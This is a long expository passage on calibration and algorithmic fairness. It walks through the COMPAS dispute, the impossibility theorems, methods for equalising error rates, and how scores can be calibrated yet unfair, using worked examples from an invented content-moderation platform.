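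Counting people equally doesn't suit every question. If a platform wants to know what share of its removals are mistakes, every post should count once, and the auditor need only widen the intervals to allow for several posts by one person. DiCiccio and colleagues also give an estimator for this case, but they recommend counting people equally because otherwise, for example, patients who can afford frequent tests would dominate the results of a medical test.

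Comparing groups directly also requires that they share some scores. If a lending model gave every man a score below 0.5 and every woman a score above it, there would be nothing to compare, and the model would satisfy sufficiency whatever the actual default rates were. Conditional calibration would still be testable, because it compares each group's default rates with that group's own scores. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a measure that gives more weight to scores at which both groups are well represented, but the measure adds up signed differences, so differences in opposite directions can cancel.

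DiCiccio and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports a check for the same kind of bias in a real product, "People Also Viewed", which recommends profiles similar to the one a member is looking at. Among recommended members with the same score, women formed more connections than men, so the model's scores were too low for women. The researchers put the gap at 13.3%. A shortage of data on women was an unlikely cause, since women made up 45% of the recommended members whose gender was recorded as male or female.

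### Missing groups and selected samples

LinkedIn relies on members to state their own gender, ethnicity or disability. More than 10 million had shared some of this information, according to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, but the company lacks it for many others. If the members who answer differ from those who don't, a test may be accurate for those who answer but wrong for the rest, and collecting more data from members who answer won't fix this.

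Wrong group labels usually make groups look more alike. In the earlier example of offsetting errors, 66% of group A's 200 posts that score 0.6 are bullying, compared with 45% of group B's 80. If the records assign a random 10% of each group's posts to the other group, the figures become 65% and 50%, and the difference shrinks from 21 points to about 15.

An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this. If a and b are the true numbers of bullying posts in the two groups, the recorded counts are 0.9a + 0.1b = 122.4 for group A and 0.1a + 0.9b = 45.6 for group B. Solving the equations gives the original 132 and 36, and the same method recovers the group sizes. The corrected estimates have wider intervals. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues suggest deliberately adding random errors to group records to protect members' privacy, then correcting the results in this way.

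The correction is less reliable when a program guesses the group from a name or writing style, because the guesses may depend on the outcome. A program that associates insults with group B will assign too many bullying posts to that group. The classifier will then seem to underestimate bullying by group B even if its scores are correct.

A sample taken only from flagged cases leaves scores below the threshold unchecked. If the platform labels only posts that score 0.6 or more, it will find just one of group B's two cancelling errors. It will find that the high scores are too high, but not that the 700 posts at 0.1 contain 28 more bullying posts than expected. DiCiccio and colleagues call estimates below the threshold "merely suggestive" when nobody has observed the outcomes there, and they propose lowering the threshold temporarily to collect some outcomes. A moderation platform can collect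 them without removing any posts, by sending a random sample of low-scoring posts to reviewers.

Selecting posts by score doesn't bias the comparison at the scores that remain, but selecting them by user complaints does. Suppose users report half of the bullying posts and a tenth of the harmless ones. Of the 200 posts in the calibrated group B that score 0.3, they report 30 bullying and 14 harmless posts, so the bullying rate among reported posts is 68% instead of 30%. If the other group's users report harmless posts more readily, the auditor will also find a false difference between the groups. Even a random sample is misleading if the reviewers' labels are biased.

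### Many overlapping groups

A classifier can be calibrated for women and for teenagers but not for teenage girls. *Multicalibration* requires calibration in every group in a large collection, where the groups may overlap. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, used alone or in any combination, define 59,048 groups, not counting the whole population.

Testing many groups produces false alarms. Someone who tests 41 perfectly calibrated groups, each at the usual 5% level, should expect about two to fail. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses wider intervals to limit the chance of any false alarm across all the tests to about 5%. It also tests a set of cases, or a group within it, only if that set or group has at least 100 cases, with at least 10 expected positives and 10 expected negatives. If the invented platform applied the same rule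 at each score, it would mark group B's posts at 0.6 and 0.9 as untested, which is better than reporting that it found no problem.

Modenesi and colleagues group cases by similar characteristics instead of similar scores. When they applied the method to APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, predicted mortality was more than twice the actual rate in a low-risk set containing half of the stays with a prediction. The method measures only the average error within each set, so it can't establish calibration at every score.

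Guy and colleagues reduce many groups to one number. They compute each group's Kuiper statistic, D, and its expected level of noise, σ, then take the largest adjusted value:

M = the maximum over all groups of D × (σ for the whole population / σ for the group).

The researchers tested this on a model that predicts whether Californian households have a tablet computer, using 134,094 households and up to 1,000 automatically generated groups. Recalibrating the model reduced M from 0.057 to 0.017. Without the adjustment for noise, the largest statistic rose from 0.41 to 0.53, as if recalibration had made the model worse. In the groups with these values, chance alone would produce about half of the 0.41 and about a third of the 0.53.

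In a fairness audit, the adjustment can make a large error in a small group look minor. If a population of 10,000 contains a group of 100 with a similar spread of scores, the group's noise is about ten times the population's. A net error of 30 points in the group then counts as only 3 points, and a modest error in the whole population can hide it. Anyone who reports M should therefore also report the unadjusted error and its interval for each group of particular concern.

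Even a perfect model has a positive estimated multicalibration error in a finite sample. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) uses artificial data for which the researchers know the exact probabilities. When they used those probabilities as predictions, the estimated error was above zero at every sample size they tried. *MCGrad* (2025) describes software for improving multicalibration that has been used on hundreds of models at Meta. But estimating a model's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated model, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows.

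### When a result expires

An estimate describes the version of the model that produced the scores. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a bias audit of language models three times over 13 months, using 248,400 requests in total. Each model decided how much to invest in fictional startups whose founders differed only in name and university. The audit measured differences in investment rather than calibration, because fictional startups have no outcomes to compare with predictions.

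Of the four models in the first audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available through the same service under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts again, and the overall pattern of its biases had changed (p = 0.005). Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French over white American names had fallen from 0.30 to zero. No single change passed the strictest statistical test, so the evidence supports only a change in the overall pattern. There was no further detectable change when the test was repeated five weeks later, so random variation between runs is a less likely explanation.

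The newer models that replaced the original four also showed different patterns. DeepSeek's original model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor 33 points more often. Every model in every audit favoured elite universities, but the size of the bias changed. Calibration depends on that size, because a new version can rank posts in the same order as the old one but give them different probabilities.

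New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year. Facchini recommends repeating audits when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals, and recording which version produced each response. Repeating an audit of a moderation classifier can take little work, because the platform can run the new version on posts that reviewers have already labelled and recalculate the gaps. It should also do this regularly when an outside company supplies the model, since the company may change it without notice. The old labels are no longer enough when the posts change, for example because people have invented new insults.

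## Why can it not be combined with equal error rates?

A score can pass every check for calibration and still produce very different error rates in two groups. This combination started the best-known dispute about fairness in classifiers. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued that COMPAS, a reoffending score sold by Northpointe, is biased against Black defendants. Broward County uses the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In one case, COMPAS gave 8 out of 10 to an 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, but she faced no new charges in the next two years. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery got a 3, and later went to prison for breaking into a warehouse.

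### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a rating of 5 or more as a prediction that someone will reoffend, and treats a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Not rearrested, rated 1–4 | Not rearrested, rated 5–10 | Rearrested, rated 1–4 | Rearrested, rated 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
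| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

COMPAS's false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Its false negative rate was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. Its errors therefore tended to be too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white defendants.

Northpointe replied that a high rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants rated 5 or more, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Other researchers defended COMPAS as calibrated, and Chouldechova's comparison of reoffending rates at each rating supports them.

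ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they divided the same counts by different totals. COMPAS gave a score of 5 or more to 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants who did not reoffend. ProPublica divided these counts by the number of defendants in each group who did not reoffend, which gives 45% of 1,795 Black defendants and 23% of 1,488 white defendants. Northpointe divided them by the number in each group who scored 5 or more, which gives 37% of 2,174 Black defendants and 41% of 854 white defendants.

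The disparity in false high ratings persisted when ProPublica raised its cut-off, which some critics had thought too low. When it counted only ratings of 8 or more as high, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high rating. A more serious problem was a mistake in assembling the records, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). This mistake distorts the predictive values but hardly affects the error rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains after the correction.

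The defence also relies on calibration that is only approximate. In a separate analysis of how soon people reoffended, ProPublica found that white defendants rated high risk reoffended at 3.6 times the rate of those rated low risk, while for Black defendants the ratio was 3.0. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). But small departures from calibration can't explain a false positive rate twice as high in one group as in the other, and a perfectly calibrated score would also have produced a gap.

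### One equation links the rates

Chouldechova showed why with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. The group has pN positives, and the system flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each true positive, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N negatives gives

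FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are too. The exceptions are systems that flag no positives or make no false positives.

In ProPublica's data, the base rate is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first factor is 1.06 and 0.65, respectively. If COMPAS had a predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% for both groups, its false positive rate would still be 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

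The invented platform's first classifier shows the same effect. With a threshold of 0.8, 80% of its removals were correct in each group, but its error rates differed. If it had caught the same share of bullying in group B as in group A, with removals still 80% correct, group B's false positive rate would have risen from 2.5% to 3.75%, well below group A's 10%.

These gaps matter when a high rating brings a penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone with a high rating the longer of two sentences. Among people who would not have reoffended, the groups' average sentences then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. If a high rating added a year, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 11 weeks longer on average than white defendants who would not have, based on ProPublica's figures.

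Chouldechova's equation shows that equal error rates conflict with equal predictive values. But a calibrated score can have unequal predictive values, as the two-group example does at a threshold of 0.5, so the conflict with calibration itself needs a different proof.

### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, replaces error rates with two conditions that need no threshold. *Balance for the positive class* requires the positives to have the same average score in each group, and *balance for the negative class* requires the same of the negatives. The calibrated two-group example fails both conditions.

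| | Average score of bullying posts | Average score of harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Group B | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The proof takes two steps. When a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of the group's negatives and y the average score of its positives. The group's average is a mixture of the two, so

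(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

For group A, this gives x = 0.515 × (1 − y), and for group B, x = 0.244 × (1 − y). If both groups have the same x and y, both equations can hold only when 1 − y is zero. Then y is 1 and x is 0, so every bullying post scores 1 and every harmless post scores 0.

Perfect prediction is therefore one exception to the theorem. Equal base rates are the other, because the two equations become the same and any x and y that fit one group also fit the other. A platform could then satisfy all three conditions by giving every post the base rate as its score, but the scores would be useless for telling posts apart.

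Equal base rates make balance possible but do not guarantee it. Suppose that half of the posts in each of two groups are bullying. In the first group, half of the posts score 0.2 and half score 0.8, while in the second every post scores 0.5. Both sets of scores can be calibrated. But harmless posts average 0.32 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, only because the classifier has less information about the second group.

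Weakening calibration to group mean calibration doesn't avoid the conflict, because the proof uses only the fact that each group's average score equals its base rate. Sufficiency also conflicts with equal error rates at every threshold. The platform can turn a score that satisfies sufficiency into a calibrated one by applying the same conversion table to everyone. If positives had the same distribution of scores in every group before the conversion, and so did negatives, this will still be true afterward. Reich and Vijaykumar separately prove the conflict with sufficiency for any score that leaves some uncertainty about the outcome.

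Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can almost meet all three conditions only if prediction is almost perfect or base rates are almost equal. Demographic parity conflicts with calibration more directly. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so groups with different base rates can't have the same average score.

### Does the gap appear at every threshold?

If two groups had equal error rates at every threshold, positives would have the same average score in both groups, and so would negatives. The theorem rules this out, so the error rates must differ at some threshold. But a platform uses only one or a few thresholds, and the theorem doesn't show that the rates differ at those.

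*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) gives a condition under which the gap in error rates appears at every threshold. The *likelihood ratio* at a score is the share of group A's cases with that score divided by the share of group B's. It is *monotone* if it never reverses direction as the score rises. In the calibrated two-group example, the ratio rises at every step, from 400/700 (0.57) to 300/200 (1.5), 200/80 (2.5) and 100/20 (5).

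Camp proves that in such cases the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate at every threshold that flags some people but not everyone. The scores don't have to be probabilities, as long as they satisfy sufficiency and the share of positives rises with the score.

At least one of the gaps also has a minimum size. Either group B's false negative rate divided by group A's is at least the ratio of A's base rate to B's, or group A's false positive rate divided by group B's is at least the ratio of B's share of negatives to A's. In ProPublica's data, the ratio of false negative rates was 1.70, compared with a minimum of 1.31, and the ratio of false positive rates was 1.91, compared with a minimum of 1.25. The base rates therefore guaranteed a disparity, but a smaller one than ProPublica found. The rest came from how COMPAS spread its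 ratings within each group.

Camp confirms that the likelihood ratio rises with the COMPAS rating and cites earlier work that found the same pattern in models of lending, police searches and law school admissions. The condition is common enough that we should expect error rates to differ between groups with different base rates. Camp doubts that such a gap can measure unfairness in these settings, but warns against using the theorem as an excuse not to check for harm. The theorems do not settle the moral question of which criterion to give up.

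### How much has to give

The impossibility theorems describe a perfect state that nobody can reach. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, published by Hadi Elzayn and Jacob Goldin in January 2026, measures how far a score must fall short. It applies to any score that is calibrated in the whole population, whether or not it is calibrated in each group. For groups a and b, the identity is

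w₁D₁ + w₀D₀ + Σ w(s)M(s) = MSE × [P(A = a | Y = 1) − P(A = a | Y = 0)].

The terms on the left measure the differences between the groups:

- D₁ is the average score of the positives in group a minus the average score of the positives in group b.
- D₀ is the same difference among the negatives.
- M(s) is the share of positives at score s in group a minus the share at that score in group b. It is zero at every score if the classifier is conditionally calibrated.

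Each difference has a weight, w. For D₁, the weight is the share of all cases that are positive, multiplied by group a's share of those positives and by group b's share. The other weights are calculated the same way, with the negatives or the cases with a given score in place of the positives. A difference therefore counts most when it covers many cases and both groups are well represented among them.

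On the right, MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between a case's score and its outcome. The bracket is group a's share of the positives minus its share of the negatives, which is zero only when the base rates are equal. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

In the two-group example, group A wrote 340 of the 536 bullying posts (63.4%) and 660 of the 1,464 harmless ones (45.1%), so the bracketed term is 0.1835. The table shows the identity applied to the calibrated classifier and to one that gives every post a score of 0.268, the overall share of bullying.

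| | Calibrated classifier | Every post scores 0.268 |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance among bullying posts | 0.184 × 0.0622 = 0.0114 | 0 |
| Imbalance among harmless posts | 0.0796 × 0.1812 = 0.0144 | 0 |
| Miscalibration within groups | 0 | 0.144 × 0.25 = 0.0360 |
| Total before rounding | 0.0259 | 0.0360 |
| MSE × difference in group share | 0.141 × 0.1835 = 0.0259 | 0.196 × 0.1835 = 0.0360 |

All of the calibrated classifier's unfairness is error imbalance. The constant score is the same for every post, so it has no error imbalance, but it is too low for group A and too high for group B. It is also less accurate, so its total unfairness is greater.

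The proof splits the covariance between group and outcome, a measure of how strongly the two are linked, into three parts. The first is the miscalibration term, which is the part of the link that the score misses. The second is the part the score captures that reflects real differences in outcome. The third is the error imbalance, the part the score captures that separates the groups even among posts with the same outcome. In the example the covariance is 0.0360, and with a perfect score the second part would be all of it. But the calibrated classifier gives bullying posts an average score of 0.47 and harmless ones 0.19, a difference of 0.28 instead of 1, so the second part is only 28% of the covariance. The other 72%, or 0.0259, must be miscalibration, error imbalance or a mix of the two.

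Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the COMPAS data and three other standard data sets. They trained four kinds of model with increasing amounts of information about each defendant, excluding race, and adjusted each model to be calibrated overall. The measured total closely followed the formula and shrank as the models became more accurate. Because the identity is a theorem, this result mainly confirms that its terms can be estimated from samples of ordinary size.

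In their second experiment, which is more relevant to practice, they applied popular methods for making models fairer, including several from the Fairlearn toolkit. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. Most also made the model less accurate, which enlarged the budget. When they penalised a model for error imbalance, raising the penalty reduced the imbalance but increased miscalibration by more. On the COMPAS data, penalising imbalance among people who reoffended reversed the direction of the imbalance among those who didn't.

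Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together. This is true of the total, but its signed terms can cancel. In the earlier case of two groups with equal base rates, the budget is zero, yet the better-understood group's bullying posts score 0.18 higher on average than the other group's, and its harmless posts score 0.18 lower. These differences have equal weights, so they cancel. If both groups had started with a constant score of 0.5, improving the classifier for only one would have raised accuracy and created both gaps, while the total stayed at zero. An auditor should therefore report each term separately.

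### Equalising one error rate

A conditionally calibrated classifier can still have one kind of error equal across groups. Pleiss and colleagues measure a group's false positives by the average score of its negatives, and its false negatives by one minus the average score of its positives. Under calibration, these two errors rise or fall together within a group, so the platform can equalise one of them only by making the classifier worse on both for the group it serves better.

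Their method does this by withholding information. For a random fraction α of the group, it replaces the score with the group's base rate. The scores are still calibrated, because the expected share of positives in a random sample of the group equals the base rate.

In the two-group example, the false negative measure is 0.459 for group A and 0.643 for group B. Giving all of group A's posts a score of 0.34 would raise its measure to 0.66, so the fraction needed to match group B is

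α = (0.643 − 0.459) / (0.66 − 0.459) ≈ 0.91.

The platform would have to discard 91% of group A's scores. The average score of group A's harmless posts would rise from 0.24 to 0.33, while group B's would stay at 0.16. The gap in the other kind of error would therefore more than double.

The platform's decisions would also be unequal. With a threshold of 0.5, it would miss about 95% of group A's bullying posts, compared with 66% of group B's, because almost all of group A's posts would now score 0.34. The method equalises average scores, but that does not equalise error rates after a threshold is applied.

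Equalising the false positive measure instead is impossible here. Group B's harmless posts would need an average score of 0.236, but even replacing every score in group B with the group's base rate raises the average only to 0.196. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem with COMPAS. To match the false positive measures of Black and white defendants, they would have needed a classifier for white defendants that was worse than having no information. On income data, they could equalise false negatives between men and women, but the gap in false positives grew. The method did little damage only on a small set of heart patients, where the error measures were already similar for the two age groups.

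They object to their own method because it helps nobody in the group with more errors and randomly selects who in the other group gets a worse prediction. They prove that no method can reduce this burden while keeping the scores calibrated, though a cleverer one might spread it more evenly. They suggest collecting better data on the group with more errors, which would narrow the gap by improving predictions rather than worsening them.

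### Equal error rates at one threshold

The theorem for scores concerns averages, so it doesn't rule out a calibrated score with equal error rates at one chosen threshold. The simplest way to get equal error rates is to keep the score unchanged and use a different threshold for each group. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova tried something similar with the COMPAS data, changing how the ratings were interpreted so that they were wrong equally often for both races. The share of correct predictions of reoffending stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. The predictive values were therefore no longer roughly equal, and the same rating no longer led to the same prediction for everyone.

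Reich and Vijaykumar instead change the scores so that a single threshold produces equal error rates. Their method relies on the fact that a set of decisions can come from a calibrated score and a threshold t if, in each group, the share of positives is at least t among the flagged cases and below t among the rest. Given decisions that meet this condition and have equal error rates, one can build calibrated scores that produce them.

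In the two-group example with a threshold of 0.5, the platform keeps group B's scores, so it removes 100 posts, of which 66 are bullying. In group A, it picks at random 97 of the 100 posts that score 0.9 and 46 of the 200 that score 0.6. On average, 115 of these 143 posts (80%) are bullying, so it gives them all a new score of 0.80. The other 857 get 0.26, the share of bullying among them. The scores are now calibrated in both groups, and the threshold gives these results.

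| | Posts removed | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, old scores | 300 | 13.6% | 38% | 70% |
| Group A, new scores | 143 | 4.3% | 66% | 80% |
| Group B | 100 | 4.2% | 66% | 66% |

Both criteria now hold, apart from rounding, but the platform catches 95 fewer bullying posts in group A. The single threshold also hides a difference in treatment. A post that originally scored 0.6 has a 23% chance of removal if its writer is in group A, compared with 100% in group B. The platform would have made the same decisions if it had kept the old scores and openly used a separate lottery for group A.

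The equality depends on the threshold. If the platform raises it to 0.7, it still removes 143 posts from group A but only 20 from group B, whose false negative rate rises to 91%. If the platform lowers it to 0.2, it removes every post from group A. A score with more levels would produce less abrupt changes, and Reich and Vijaykumar design theirs to stay as close as possible to the original predictions. They can also make the equality hold over a range of thresholds, but this reduces accuracy and is possible in fewer cases. The method therefore lacks the main practical advantage of conditional calibration, its independence from the threshold.

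The method can equalize error rates only if the data allow accurate enough predictions. Suppose the threshold is 0.25, between the two base rates, and the classifier can't distinguish between posts within a group. The only calibrated scores are then 0.34 for all of group A and 0.196 for all of group B, so the platform has to remove every post from group A and none from group B.

On the COMPAS data, Reich and Vijaykumar eliminated the racial gap in error rates at a threshold of 0.54 while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had failed on the same data, but they were trying to equalise average scores, so the two results don't conflict. Reich and Vijaykumar's result is also consistent with Camp's theorem, because the altered scores no longer have a monotone likelihood ratio.

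In a second application, a model predicted whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and bills, and a hypothetical lender used the predictions to approve loans. With the most accurate scores, the lender approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1% of those with less. Adjusting the scores brought both rates to 72.7% and raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Leaving sensitive information out of the model, a common alternative, lowered the rates to 60.3% and 51.8% and raised the loss by 14%. The adjustment helped less educated applicants partly by reducing approvals for creditworthy people with more education, but both groups did better than when sensitive information was left out.

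### Accepting small gaps

A regulator might ask only that every gap be small. Elzayn and Goldin cite a 2023 study by Bell and colleagues, which found that models, especially accurate ones, can often satisfy several criteria at once if small violations are allowed. Their own identity lets us calculate how small those violations can be.

In the two-group example, the weights on the two kinds of error imbalance add up to 0.243, and the weights on miscalibration add up to at most 0.25. If no gap were larger than g, the weighted total would be at most 0.493g. At the present accuracy the total must be 0.0259, so at least one gap must be 5.2 percentage points or more, however the platform adjusts its scores. If the scores are calibrated in each group, the average score of either the bullying posts or the harmless posts must differ between the groups by at least 10.6 points. Every gap could be below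 1 point only if the platform cut the mean squared error from 0.141 to less than 0.027.

These limits are necessary but may not be sufficient, because a score that meets them may not exist. They also shrink as the difference in base rates shrinks. A tolerance of 5 points may be easy to meet for two groups with base rates of 20% and 22%, but impossible for groups with base rates of 20% and 60%.

The conflict also depends on the outcome being yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin construct an exception in which the outcome is a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1. If this were the severity of a post, the classifier would detect only whether it was above or below one half, and would predict 0.75 or 0.25. One group writes 90% of the more severe posts and 10% of the milder ones, so its average severity is 0.7, against 0.3 for the other group. Within each half, the two groups' posts are equally severe.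 The predictions are then calibrated in both groups, and posts of the same severity get the same prediction whoever wrote them, although the classifier is imperfect and the groups differ. The example works only because the groups differ only in how often their posts are above one half. If one group's posts above one half were also more severe than the other's, a prediction of 0.75 would be too low for that group and too high for the other.

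## How can a score be calibrated for every group and still be unfair?

A calibrated score can be useless for telling bullying posts from other posts. Suppose the platform gives every post in group B a score of 0.196, the group's base rate, and keeps group A's scores as they were. Of the 1,000 posts that score 0.196, 196 are bullying, so the classifier is still conditionally calibrated. But no post in group B reaches a threshold of 0.5, or even 0.2.

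| Decision threshold | Bullying found in group A | Group B, original scores | Group B, every post 0.196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 210 of 340 (62%) | 66 of 196 (34%) | 0 of 196 |
| 0.2 | 300 of 340 (88%) | 126 of 196 (64%) | 0 of 196 |

Calibrated scores stay calibrated when they are averaged, because the average equals the share of positives among the merged cases, just as the average score above a threshold equals the share of positives there. Anyone can therefore merge scores, discard the information that distinguished the cases, and still pass the test.

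Calibration limits how bad a score can be. Pleiss and colleagues show that the only constant score calibrated for a group is the group's base rate, and that no other calibrated score has larger average errors. A calibrated score can be uninformative, but it can't rank people backwards. Sufficiency is a weaker test, and a score that ranks people backwards can pass it. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a score equal to one minus each person's true risk.

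### Who is harmed

Whom a flat score harms depends on what the system does to people above the threshold, and on which side of the threshold the group's average lies. When the action is a penalty, such as removing a post, a flat score below the threshold protects everyone in group B from it. At a threshold of 0.5, the 34 harmless posts that the platform used to remove stay up, while group A still loses 90 harmless posts. But the people whom group B's members bully are worse off, because 66 bullying posts that the platform used to remove also stay up.

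When the action is a benefit, the same flat score denies it to the people who deserve it. If the numbers described scholarship applicants and a positive meant someone who would finish the course, 196 people in group B would finish but none would get the money. In a hypothetical case from Long, officials use a rearrest score to give cash to people at high risk instead of detaining them. A group with flat scores below the threshold would avoid detention under a detention policy but get no cash under this one.

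A threshold below the group's average reverses the effects. At a threshold of 0.15, the platform would remove all of group B's posts, including 804 harmless ones. With the original scores, it would remove 174 harmless posts.

Flat scores also increase total harm. With a cost ratio of 4 and the matching threshold of 20%, they raise group B's loss from 454 to 784.

### Discarding information on purpose

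Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in postcodes where more people default. The bank bases its scores on the postcode alone and ignores income and credit history.

For example, suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%, and its applicants come from two postcodes.

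| Postcode | White applicants | Black applicants | Default rate for each race |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| South | 200 | 800 | 30% |

The bank approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, so it approves 82% of white applicants and 11% of Black applicants. Its scores are perfectly calibrated for both races. But suppose that half of the southern applicants of each race have a sound credit history and default 10% of the time, as everyone in the north does, while the other half default 50% of the time. The bank has refused 400 creditworthy Black applicants and 100 creditworthy white applicants. If it had used credit histories, it would have approved 56% of Black applicants.

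This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Redlining costs a bank money because the bank turns away people who would have been profitable customers. Economists call it taste-based discrimination when a decision maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group.

*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* notes that an auditor who has only the scores and the outcomes can't detect this. A score of 0.3 for everyone in the south would be the best estimate if no credit histories existed. The auditor needs the information the bank left out, and can then check whether it predicts default among people with the same score. In the example it does, since applicants who score 0.3 default 10% or 50% of the time, depending on their history. This doesn't prove bad intent, because better data can be expensive to collect. But a bank that already holds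 the credit histories would need a good reason for ignoring them.

Merging scores can also work against one group while favouring another. Suppose the platform starts again from the calibrated version and merges the three highest scores in each group. In group A, 600 posts score 0.5, because 300 of them are bullying. In group B, 300 posts score 0.42, because 126 of them are bullying. At a threshold of 0.5, the platform removes all 600 posts from group A, half of them harmless, and none from group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the equivalent for pretrial detention. If the average white defendant is low-risk, a court system can give all white defendants scores close to that average, so that judges detain none of them.

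Checking false positive rates as well may not help. Corbett-Davies and Goel took estimates of violent reoffending from the COMPAS data and gradually merged the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants, keeping the detention threshold at 25%. They measured the quality of the scores by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. As the scores got worse, the false positive rate for Black defendants fell, and it matched the rate for white defendants when the AUC had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57. By then, which Black defendants judges would have detained depended largely on chance rather than risk.

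Broad categories such as "low", "medium" and "high" can also be calibrated but unfair. Someone can choose different cut-offs for each group so that "high" corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both. Judges who detain everyone in the "high" category will then detain some members of one group while releasing equally risky members of the other. Using the same cut-offs for everyone is fairer, but the categories will usually fail the calibration test because the groups' risks are spread differently within each category. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a failure with this cause never exceeds one step on the scale, so it can't explain why women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a score of 5.

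### Information that is missing by accident

Scores can be less informative about one group without anyone discarding information. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender whose algorithm is built to maximise returns. Few people in a poor community repay their loans, so the algorithm learns mainly to distinguish between applicants elsewhere and gives everyone in the community the same low probability of repaying. The lender then refuses the members who would have repaid, just as a lender who disliked them would.

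American credit scores show a milder version of this problem. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit records of 50 million people to data on their mortgages, incomes and ethnicity. They checked whether rejected mortgage applicants had repaid other debts, such as car loans, to find out whether they were good risks. The AUC of a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others.

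Neither using a separate model for each group nor using more advanced machine learning made much difference. About half of the gap in accuracy came from the contents of people's credit files, for example because the files covered few loans or few years. Someone who has rarely been able to borrow has little credit history, so past refusals make the next lending decision less accurate.

Blattner and Nelson measured precision, not calibration, and this kind of noise needn't make a group's scores too high or too low on average. They estimated that making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whose rejections were mistakes, judged by the better information. These estimates come from a model of lenders' decisions that assumes risk and noise follow bell curves and leaves out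 interest rates. The direct comparison of AUCs is firmer evidence, though part of that gap may exist because some groups' defaults are harder to predict no matter what data is used.

Well-meant design choices can have the same effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that designers often drop a feature because it predicts better for one group than for another. Dropping it can make the scores less informative for everyone. If the outcomes are measured accurately, Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to keep the feature and let the model weight it differently for each group.

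### Errors that cancel inside a group

Calibration in a group is also an average over its members, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose half of group B's members at each score are teenagers and half are adults, and the teenagers more often use insults as jokes.

| Score | Teenagers' posts | Of these, bullying | Adults' posts | Of these, bullying | Bullying in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
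| 0.1 | 350 | 14 (4%) | 350 | 56 (16%) | 10% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 15 (15%) | 100 | 45 (45%) | 30% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 40 | 32 (80%) | 60% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 (80%) | 10 | 10 (100%) | 90% |

The scores for Group B are perfectly calibrated overall, but every score is too high for teenagers and too low for adults. At a threshold of 0.5, the platform removes 50 posts by teenagers and 50 by adults. Of the removed posts, 26 of the teenagers' are harmless, compared with 8 of the adults'.

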